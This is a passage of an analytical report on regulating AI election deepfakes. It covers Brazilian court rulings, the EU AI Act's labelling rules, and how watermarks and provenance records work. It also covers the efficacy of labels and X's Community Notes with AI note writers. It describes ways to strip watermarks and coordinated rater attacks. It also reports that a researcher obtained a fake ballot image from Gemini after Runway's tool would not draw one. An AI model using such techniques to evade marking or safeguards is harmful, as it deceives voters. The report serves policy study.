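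Mendonça wrote that satire, exaggeration and football metaphors were legitimate. He objected that the players looked real enough to confuse some viewers, and that people watch short videos quickly and without context. He also distinguished criticism from factual accusation. A politician may generally say that an opponent tolerates organised crime, but needs some evidence to say that the opponent took its money.

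This approach to satire is more lenient than South Korea's, and the order was narrower than the party had asked for. But few Brazilians are likely to have thought the president had played a match against Flávio Bolsonaro. The order also seems inconsistent with the court's own ban, because if the video was a realistic fake of real people meant to harm a candidacy, a label should not have made it legal. Judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but argued that the video broke both the labelling rule and the ban. He said that inventing speech for someone is illegal even if it deceives no one or flatters the person shown, because voters should decide on the basis of real events.

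### The AI Jair Bolsonaro

The court faced that disagreement in a more important case. Jair Bolsonaro, sentenced to 27 years for leading a coup attempt, was under house arrest when his party held its convention on 25 July. An AI version of him appeared there and urged support for Flávio. Party leaders had discussed such videos the year before, according to Folhapress' *Plano do PL para contornar campanha sem Bolsonaro*. Some members objected that candidates he did not support could fake his endorsement too.

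Lula's party and its allies complained that the video was early campaigning and used a banned deepfake. By 30 July, Moraes and the electoral court's new president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had taken opposite sides, according to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026). The ruling came on 1 September, 38 days after the convention and 33 days before the first round of voting. More than 50 other cases could depend on it, including some about fake endorsements and invented polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

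The court voted 4–3 not to act against the video. It treated the convention as a private party event held before Flávio's candidacy was official, and did not consider the endorsement public campaign advertising, according to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). The judges also held that streaming a convention online does not automatically make an endorsement there early campaigning. They decided that AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). In a further vote, which Meio News reports as 5–2, they limited the ban to campaign advertising.

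The realism test is an improvement because it protects cartoons and obvious jokes. The exemption for conventions is harder to defend, because a clip from a streamed event can reach as many voters as an advertisement, and a party could use its convention to show material that is banned from its advertisements. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, notes that the court found nothing to punish in the most discussed deepfake of the election.

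But the video probably misled few people about anything important. Jair Bolsonaro did back his son, and everybody at the convention knew the father could not be there. An ordinary campaign speech could mislead voters more. South Korea's law would still ban realistic videos like this one and "AI Yoon" in the last 90 days before an election.

### How the two systems compare

| | South Korea | Brazil |
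|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the ban | Parliament | The electoral court |
| When it applies | The last 90 days | Throughout the campaign, in campaign advertising |
| Effect of a label | None during the 90 days | None for deepfakes; required for other AI content |
| Who orders a removal | Election officials | Judges, though platforms must act on some content without an order |
| Heaviest penalty | Seven years in prison, and loss of office | Loss of candidacy or office |

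South Korea's system is faster and more uniform than Brazil's because officials can request a deletion without a hearing, and they make thousands of requests in a campaign. Brazil's judges give reasons that the losing side can read and dispute, but this takes time, and the reasons have not always been consistent. Within three weeks, the court approved the removal of a joke about football and allowed a faked presidential endorsement.

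The court had legal grounds for treating the two cases differently, mainly the missing label and the private event. But the first decision went against an ally of Lula and the second in favour of Flávio Bolsonaro, whose father had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court. The votes were not simply partisan, since Dias Toffoli, who voted with them, was appointed by Lula, and all seven judges had supported the order about the football match. The court will still be suspected of partisanship, because it both writes and applies the rules and decided one of its main cases by a single vote.

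Some of the inconsistency comes from the rules. Coura, de Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the distinction between deepfakes and other AI content dates from a time when making a deepfake meant altering real footage. Text-to-video models can now produce the same result without any footage, so two very similar clips can fall under different rules.

Platforms in both countries have a reason to delete too much. Brazil's liability rule creates this incentive much as California's AB 2655 does, and it goes further by making platforms responsible for copies. But if a platform in Brazil removes a post on its own initiative for attacking the voting system or inciting crimes against democracy, it must tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post. Brazil's electoral court took on these powers after Jair Bolsonaro spent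 years attacking the country's voting machines, and its defenders think doing too little is the greater risk.

### Whether the bans protect voters

Nobody appears to have measured whether either ban changed what voters believed or how they voted. The football video's 30,600 views amount to about one for every 5,000 Brazilian voters, so removing it can't have mattered much to the election. South Korea's law would allow a better test of whether a ban reduces the number of fakes. Because the ban starts on a fixed date, a researcher could run the same detector over posts from the weeks just before and after it.

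The bans should work best against people with something to lose. Many of the AI attack ads in the American midterms would have been illegal in both countries, and a candidate who might forfeit the office has a strong reason not to run them. An anonymous forger like the one in Slovakia has little reason to fear prison. If official campaigns' fakes mostly repeat the claims in their ordinary ads, the bans are better at removing the less dangerous kind of fake.

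Neither country's ban reaches far into private messages. Brazil exempts messages that people send to each other or to restricted groups by consent. The text of South Korea's law has no such exemption, but people often share the fakes in closed online spaces. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that this was exposing the limits of enforcement (*Deepfakes, real votes*, 2026).

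## Labelling AI-made media: the EU's AI Act and tests of whether labels work

The European Union relies mainly on disclosure to deal with election deepfakes and, unlike South Korea and Brazil, has no general ban on them. Its main rule is Article 50 of the 2024 AI Act. Companies that offer AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. People who use a generator professionally must tell the audience when the result is a deepfake.

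### What Article 50 requires

The developer's mark has to be machine-readable, so it can be invisible to viewers. It goes on AI-made images, audio, video and text, whether or not the content is political. Spelling correction, noise removal and other minor edits are exempt.

People must be able to notice the user's disclosure without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough. The Act defines deepfakes as realistic AI images, audio or video of people, objects, places or events that would falsely seem authentic, whether or not the maker meant to deceive anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a video of someone resembling a politician making a speech. The definition would also cover a convincing depiction of a riot that never happened, but not one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel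 Tower.

If a work is evidently satirical, creative or fictional, the maker still has to disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a small icon beside the video. This is much milder than the large-type disclaimer that California tried to require. But the Commission reads "evidently" strictly, and the normal rule applies when a deepfake is both creative and informative. The ad in which an AI James Talarico scribbles in a Bible would probably need a full label in Europe, because it mocked him and also made claims about his beliefs.

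The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. According to the Commission's guidelines, this includes someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media. A supporter acting alone would be exempt, but a volunteer working under a party's direction would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the exemption applies.

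Article 50 of the AI Act places no labelling duty on platforms that only carry other people's posts, but the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on realistic fakes, including those made without AI, among the measures a large platform may take to reduce risks.

Another part of Article 50 requires developers to design chatbots and social media bots so that people know they are dealing with AI. An operator who built a swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe would have to disclose that every persona is AI, which would defeat the swarm's purpose.

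### What applied in August and what waited until December

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, three months before the American midterms. A few weeks earlier, the EU had passed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that gave developers four more months to mark the output of generators already on the market. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

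| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the output of a new generator | Developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of a generator released before August | Developers | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, with the lighter rule for satire and art | Professional users | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Developers | 2 August 2026 |

The delay covered every generator already in use in the summer. It ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Deepfakes made before August never need a label.

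The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Poland's office, which started work on 28 October, was the first in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also says that common EU technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

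Until those standards exist, the most detailed guidance is the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts wrote for the Commission. Developers who sign it promise to put at least two kinds of mark on images, audio and video, and to offer a free tool that detects the marks. Professional users who sign it promise to put an "AI" icon on deepfakes where viewers will see it without clicking. In a video, the icon must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that a clip cut from the middle may still carry it. Audio must begin with a spoken notice.

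By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all signed the part on marking. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the law.

### How a file carries a mark

The main standard for provenance data, the signed record stored in a file, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator records which tool made the picture and when, and calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture. It then signs the record with a secret key held only by the company behind the generator. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The hash no longer matches if someone changes the picture, and the signature fails if they change the record.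 Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry.

The signature shows who vouches for the record, but not whether the picture is truthful. Anyone can also delete the whole record, leaving an ordinary image file.

A watermark is harder to delete because it is part of the picture. In a simple textbook version, the generator gives every pixel a secret value of +1 or −1 and changes its brightness by that amount on a scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its secret value and adds up the results. In a marked picture of a million pixels, the changes add up to 1,000,000. In an unmarked one, positive and negative results mostly cancel out, so the total is usually within about 100,000 of zero.

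If someone crops the marked picture to a tenth of its area, the changes still add up to about 100,000, while chance alone would rarely produce more than about 32,000. But the detector must first line up its secret pattern with the cropped picture. Google's SynthID handles such edits with neural networks trained to add and find the mark.

Developers watermark text by changing how the model chooses words. As Masnick explains in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), a language model picks each word partly at random, and the watermark uses a secret key to make some choices slightly more likely. Someone with the key can then count how often the favoured words appear in a text.

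If, for example, the key favours half of the possible words at each step, ordinary text will contain about 50 per cent favoured words, and watermarked text perhaps 60 per cent.

| Length of text | Favoured words expected with a watermark | Chance that ordinary text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 120 | about 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | less than 1 in a billion |

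This is why the code of practice exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, which includes nearly all social media comments. If a language model had written the 2.1 million comments in the Romanian campaign, the code would not have required a watermark on a typical one.

### One image from generator to feed

Suppose a campaign consultant in an EU country uses a commercial generator to make a realistic picture of a rival mayoral candidate taking an envelope of cash. The generator adds a signed record and a watermark, and the law requires the consultant to add a visible label. The consultant leaves it off and sends the picture to supporters through a messaging app.

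The app compresses the picture and saves it as a new file, often without the record. If a supporter then takes a screenshot, the phone creates another file, which has no record of the generator. The watermark has a good chance of surviving both steps. Companies that sign the code must make their marks robust to compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible.

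The supporter posts the screenshot on a social network. The network could search it for watermarks and add a label, but Article 50 does not require it to, and each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. Without a label, other users see what looks like a news photograph. Anyone who doubts it has to guess which company's generator made it and find that company's detector. Signatories of the code have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example with a shared detector or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. SynthID may help because OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and ElevenLabs have partnered with Google on it, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

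A more careful forger can defeat the watermark too, for example by having another AI model redraw the picture. The easiest way to avoid a watermark is to use a model that never adds one. The Act requires open-source developers to provide for marking if they release a complete generator, but not if they publish only a model for others to build on. Users can also remove the marking step from software they run themselves. When Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came out in 2022, users could do this by deleting a line or two of code.

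| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| An app compresses it | Often lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Another AI model redraws it | Usually lost | Often lost |
| The forger uses a model without marking | Never there | Never there |

AI labels and watermarks can also end up on real pictures. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs that people had retouched with software such as Photoshop, and it changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. A politician could run a genuine, embarrassing photograph through an AI editor and then point to the watermark as proof that the picture was fake. This could fool people who had not seen the original, and the watermark would make the liar's dividend appear to have technical support.

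### Whether the labels and detectors work

California's AI Transparency Act, which is separate from the state's failed deepfake laws, also took effect on 2 August. It requires companies whose AI tools have at least a million monthly users to offer a free detector. The news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies that month for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The EU grace period still covered most of these products, but the California law had no such exemption.

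Platforms have also often failed to label AI-made media. In October 2025 Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which labelled about 30 per cent of them. That month the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and they had to open its description to find out. Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, but the Act put no new labelling duty on platforms, so it gives them little reason to do better.

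Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested how well this works between February and August 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The researchers first used AI tools to make false election images, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Every tool produced convincing fakes. The researchers then asked chatbots whether the images were authentic, and most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves. Chatbots failed again in a follow-up test after the California law took effect.

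Part of the explanation is probably that a chatbot looks at a picture much as a person does. It can't find a watermark unless its developer has connected it to a detector. A company may be able to fix this fairly easily for its own images, but its chatbot may then tell users that another company's fake is real because it finds no mark.

The same chatbots were much better at rejecting false claims in writing. When the researchers gave six of them common election conspiracy theories, none endorsed any, though the chatbots made some factual errors.

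The tools' refusals to make fakes were less reliable. When the researchers asked the video company Runway's tool for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons, a more robust safeguard because they are hard to mistake for photographs. Gemini, however, no longer put a visible watermark on its images. The EU law allows this, since it requires only an invisible mark from the developer and leaves the visible label to the user.

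### What labels do to belief, sharing and persuasion

The developers of the EU icon tested several designs in several member states, and participants noticed all of them easily. Versions with a word such as "modified" beside "AI" were clearer. But people can notice a label and still believe the picture or share it.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had done all the work without supervision.

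Labels may therefore do too little against harmful deepfakes while unfairly reducing trust in honest uses of AI. The Californian candidate who campaigned with a clone of his own voice would lose some trust by disclosing it, even if every word was true.

Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked people which news headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Another group, who saw a "FALSE" stamp on some of the false headlines, would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped ones but 36.2 per cent of the unstamped ones, presumably because they thought somebody had checked the headlines without a stamp.

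These figures suggest how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling helps. If it labels a share *f* of them, people share on average

16.1*f* + 36.2(1 − *f*)

per cent. This falls below 29.8 only if *f* is more than about 32 per cent. In Indicator's 2025 audit, platforms labelled about 30 per cent, so labelling at that rate would have achieved nothing overall. The calculation is only illustrative. "AI" is a weaker warning than "FALSE", and people might read less into a missing label if labels were rare.

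A label may also do little to stop a message from persuading people. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, and others saw one crediting a human expert. Nearly 95 per cent believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved or on whether they would share the message. This makes sense because the messages were presented as arguments rather than evidence, and a good reason is just as good if an AI wrote it.

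A label should matter more on a fake recording, because the recording is presented as evidence. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with deepfake videos of people confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warning viewers that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Some viewers who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty. This supports Travis Ridout's suspicion that voters who recognise an attack ad as AI-made may still absorb its claims.

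Viorela Dan's fact-checks removed much more of the damage from a fake scandal than AI labels did. A likely reason is that a fact-check tells viewers the politician did not take the bribe, while an AI label tells them only that the footage is artificial, so they could reasonably take the video for a reconstruction of a real event. If so, the most useful notice for an election deepfake would state what is false about it, but neither a generator nor a platform that detects only a watermark can supply that information.

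### Whether labels burden the wrong people

Masnick argues that the EU rules target a threat that never really materialised, and that the burden falls on people who use AI properly. A forger can strip the mark or use a model without one, while a writer who used Claude to tidy an article may have to answer accusations of cheating. Anthropic watermarks all of Claude's text worldwide, including text that Claude only edited, although the code doesn't require this for spelling corrections or translations. A watermark shows that somebody used AI but not how. Masnick is less worried that watermarking makes the writing worse, a claim that experts reject, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

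Google signed the code but made a related complaint. Massin, who heads its government affairs work with EU institutions, warns that a large number of overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to find the context they need.

The objection is strong for text and weaker for recordings of politicians. Few people have an honest reason to hide that a politician's speech is fake, and a small icon is a minor burden. Many forgers are careless. The magician Steve Kramer hired used a commercial service to fake the Biden call, and a watermark from such a service could let a fact-checker confirm a fake in minutes. The Commission says a mark should not identify the person who made the content, but if police knew which company's tool made a clip, they could ask the company for its records. That might have helped in Slovakia if the forger used a commercial tool.

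Skilled and determined forgers will still avoid marking their fakes. As honest users comply, people may come to trust unmarked material more, which would help the most dangerous fakes. Like the bans in South Korea and Brazil, Article 50 would probably affect official campaigns more than anonymous forgers.

### Marking real recordings instead

A different approach is to mark recordings that are real. A camera can sign photographs as it takes them, using the same C2PA standard that AI generators use, and a broadcaster can sign its bulletins. Forgers gain nothing by removing these signatures, whereas they can disguise a fake by removing the mark that exposes it. To pass off a fake as signed footage, they would have to forge the signature or trick the camera.

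California is trying to label both AI-made and real media. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes a three-step plan to label all AI content "fake", label much real content "real" and display the labels prominently online. As passed, a 2025 law gave large platforms until 2027 to show users the provenance data in files, and makers of cameras and recorders until 2028 to offer digital signing, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). If those duties take effect, they would cover a step that Article 50 leaves out, between an AI tool producing a file and a platform showing it to users.

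Pennycook's experiment gives some support for marking real content. For a third group, the researchers also stamped some of the true headlines "TRUE". People in that group would have shared 26.9 per cent of the unstamped false headlines, fewer than in the group without labels. Once people knew that true stories could have a stamp, they no longer took a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true.

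Some cameras already digitally sign their pictures, including Leica's M11-P from 2023 and Google's Pixel 10 phone from 2025. But in September 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image that it had not taken. Someone can also point a signing camera at a screen that is playing a deepfake. The signature would correctly show that the camera took the picture, but viewers could mistake it for proof that the event happened.

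Signing helps most with official material. If viewers had been used to seeing a verified mark on RTÉ's bulletins, they could have recognised the fake one about Catherine Connolly by its lack of a mark. That would require platforms to preserve and display the mark, and viewers to notice when it was missing.

Signed records of a file's origin help least with secret recordings. A whistleblower may fear that a signed record will reveal who made the recording. Google tries to reduce this risk on the Pixel by using a separate key for each picture, so that nobody can link two pictures to the same phone. But most phones in use don't sign anything, and won't for years. A politician caught in a genuine recording could point to the missing signature as a reason to doubt it.

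## Community Notes: corrections written by users

On X, users write short corrections, usually with a link to a source, that appear directly under a misleading post while the post stays up. A correction can explain what is false about a fake, which a label reading "AI" doesn't do. Twitter began testing this system as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Musk renamed it Community Notes after he bought the company in 2022.

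Volunteers called contributors can propose a note on any post, and other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The public sees the note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Its status can change for two weeks and then locks. X publishes the ratings and the scoring software, so outsiders can check why a note did or didn't appear.

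### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

In a simple vote, whichever side had more raters would win. An early version of Birdwatch worked this way and required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging algorithm that replaced it. The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

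μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings across the site, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software infers the axis from who agreed with whom in past ratings, without X asking contributors about their politics. In practice, the axis runs from left to right.

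The software picks the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint positions (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint and only the rest to the note's helpfulness. A note appears if its helpfulness, iₙ, is at least 0.40. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the current version also requires the note's position to be less than 0.5 from the centre, along with some other checks. X repeats the calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

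In an invented example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters sit at −1 on the axis and right-wing raters at +1. Note A accurately corrects a claim that many people on the right believe. All 27 of its left-wing raters find it helpful, and all 3 of its right-wing raters find it unhelpful. Note B gets 12 helpful ratings out of 15 from each side.

Without penalties, the model can match note A's ratings exactly by giving it a helpfulness of 0.3 and a position of −0.5. The left's predicted rating is then 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1, and the right's is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Both sides give note B an average of 0.8, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The penalties then lower both scores:

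| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 27 of 27 | 12 of 15 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 3 | 12 of 15 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Helpfulness score without penalties | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness score with penalties | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Does the public see it? | No | Yes |

The old 84 per cent rule would have shown note A and hidden note B. Another thousand left-wing raters who liked note A would raise its score only to about 0.22.

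The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine lukewarm ratings to every note. With only 10 ratings in the same proportions, note B would score 0.32 and would need about 18 ratings to pass. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the other main conditions and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Most of those notes received no ratings after their third day.

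### What a note does and when it arrives

Twitter tested notes by showing them to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others. Those who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the post. In a survey experiment in April 2022, a note also made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the main claim of a misleading tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Wojcik and most of the other researchers worked for Twitter, but outside researchers have since found effects at least as large. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared and another in which the spread of misleading posts fell by 62 per cent.

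Community Notes usually appear after most of a post's audience has seen it. Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues (2023) found that a typical tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes. Notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte, who also cites research showing that about 80 per cent of a post's engagement comes before the note. *GitSearch* (2026) gives a median of 17 hours for raters to reach agreement.

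Suppose a false post would get 100 reposts without a note. If 80 of them come before the note appears and the note cuts the other 20 by 46 per cent, it prevents about 9 reposts. This may be why an analysis of the system's full launch, cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts.

A late note can still reach some of the people who saw the post without it. X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post if a note later appears on it. In July 2026 Musk announced that X would send direct messages about note updates. According to *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026), this seemed to repeat the existing procedure. People who only scrolled past the post are harder to reach.

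### Accurate notes that never appear

Only about 9 per cent of proposed notes on X become public, though some of the rest deserve to be rejected. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024), a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election and found that 209 (74 per cent) had accurate notes that the public could not see. Euronews (2024) reported that even when a note did appear, the post got 13 times as many views as the note.

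CCDH chose the posts and judged the notes itself. It counted a note as accurate if it agreed with independent fact-checks, cited reputable sources and explained why the post was misleading. X had sued the group the year before, but a judge dismissed the case. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied that X sets a high standard for notes to keep the trust of people with different views, and that thousands of notes on elections and politics had met it in 2024 (Fortune (2024)). Both could be right, since X could have published thousands of notes while many more stayed hidden. In the three days before that election, contributors wrote about 15,000 notes on all subjects, and fewer than 6 per cent became public, according to Poynter (2024).

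DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* found 60 notes written for 29 posts that spread a rumour about the 2026 election. The posts had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, citing sources such as the county's official results page. None appeared on the posts, even after Trump had repeated the claim.

Nearly all of those 51 notes had plenty of ratings but were stuck, like note A, because the raters disagreed. More raters would not have helped. Wojcik and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a system relying on agreement might fail to surface good notes on the most divisive political topics. X could show more of these notes by lowering the threshold, but it would then publish more notes that only one side accepts. Agreement between the sides is the main reason for sceptical readers to trust a note.

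### Notes on AI-made images and video

Raters agree more easily about AI fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues collected about 150,000 pairs of posts and notes about misleading images or videos, up to January 2026. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into real footage with a false caption, edited footage and AI-made material. Hand checks found that about 90 per cent of the labels were correct. Real footage with a false caption made up 60 per cent of the images and 76 per cent of the videos, while AI-made material made up 16 per cent of the images and 13 per cent of the videos.

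The median time before someone proposed a note was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. Among videos with a proposed note, raters reached a verdict on only 36 per cent of the AI-made ones, but this was higher than the 30 per cent for miscaptioned ones, and the verdict was more often that the note was helpful. Whether a clip is AI-made is a factual question that people can often answer without taking a political side.

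AI-made images were also about one and a half times as common among the top 1 per cent of posts by engagement as in the whole collection. In Canada the average AI image got few views, but this collection contains only posts that somebody thought worth correcting, which leaves out most logo edits and harmless memes.

The advantage may not last. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree because current AI pictures contain visible errors, and they found that detection software became less accurate as image generators improved. Some contributors link to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence, although chatbots did badly at recognising election fakes in the Brennan Center's tests.

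### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began to let outside developers' software propose notes. Both people and AI write notes under this system, but only people rate them, as Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*.

X's own AI writer quickly became the largest. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that became public, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X. The software starts with posts that users have asked for a note on, or have asked Grok about, and estimates which are likely to get a public note. Versions of Grok then research the claim and write drafts, and other models reject the weak ones. Once a note is up for rating, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail. The number of notes that became public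 each day rose by 86 per cent in the first year of AI writing.

An independent test suggests that AI-written notes are good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, although the advantage was smallest among right-wing raters, and there was little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. But 13 per cent of the AI notes became public, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes. The AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

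Notes written by AI and people together have worked less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced notes that Grok drafts and contributors improve with suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made the notes more helpful, but that fewer of these notes became public than of those written by people or AI alone, largely because too few contributors took part.

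AI writing does not solve the problem of divided raters, and X's rules may steer AI writers away from divisive claims. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit according to its success rate, the share of its notes that become public minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit 500. A bot that specialised in rumours like the Los Angeles one would soon use up its allowance, however accurate its notes were. X's own writer also chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed, so it probably skips many divisive claims.

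*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, and that X's owner often spreads election conspiracy theories. Human raters can reject a bad note from X's software, but rating doesn't help when a misleading post gets no note. X has published the software's code and lets other developers compete with it, which makes bias harder to hide. People also still write many of the notes.

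### Whether coordinated raters can cheat

The fake accounts in the Romanian campaign would have had less success on Community Notes, because mass approval from one side isn't enough to publish a note. An attacker needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that a coordinated group could create such accounts and use them to fake agreement across the political divide. It also estimated the effort this would take, and X has added defences based on that work.

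Blocking a note is easier than publishing one, since the attacker only has to prevent agreement. Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated such attacks in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Bad raters who made up 5 to 20 per cent of the total could suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving most others alone. The simulations tested the basic algorithm, and X runs further checks on top of it. Outside simulations, Indicator has reported on a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

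Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving reliable raters more influence, since the current model weights all raters equally when it estimates a note's quality. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on every measure, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule added 35,945 to those that X had shown. Randomly chosen raters liked the additions about as much as the notes published by X but not selected by the rule.

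Under Laprevotte's rule, a single established account could suppress only 5.6 per cent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 per cent under the current system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, up from 4 per cent. Notes that both systems published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier under the rule.

### Meta and TikTok

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and replace it with user-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based on X's algorithm. TikTok has introduced a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested one. According to Laprevotte, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in March 2026 that Meta's system published only 6 per cent of proposed notes and was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to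 more countries. Meta has since extended it to Spanish-speaking Latin America.

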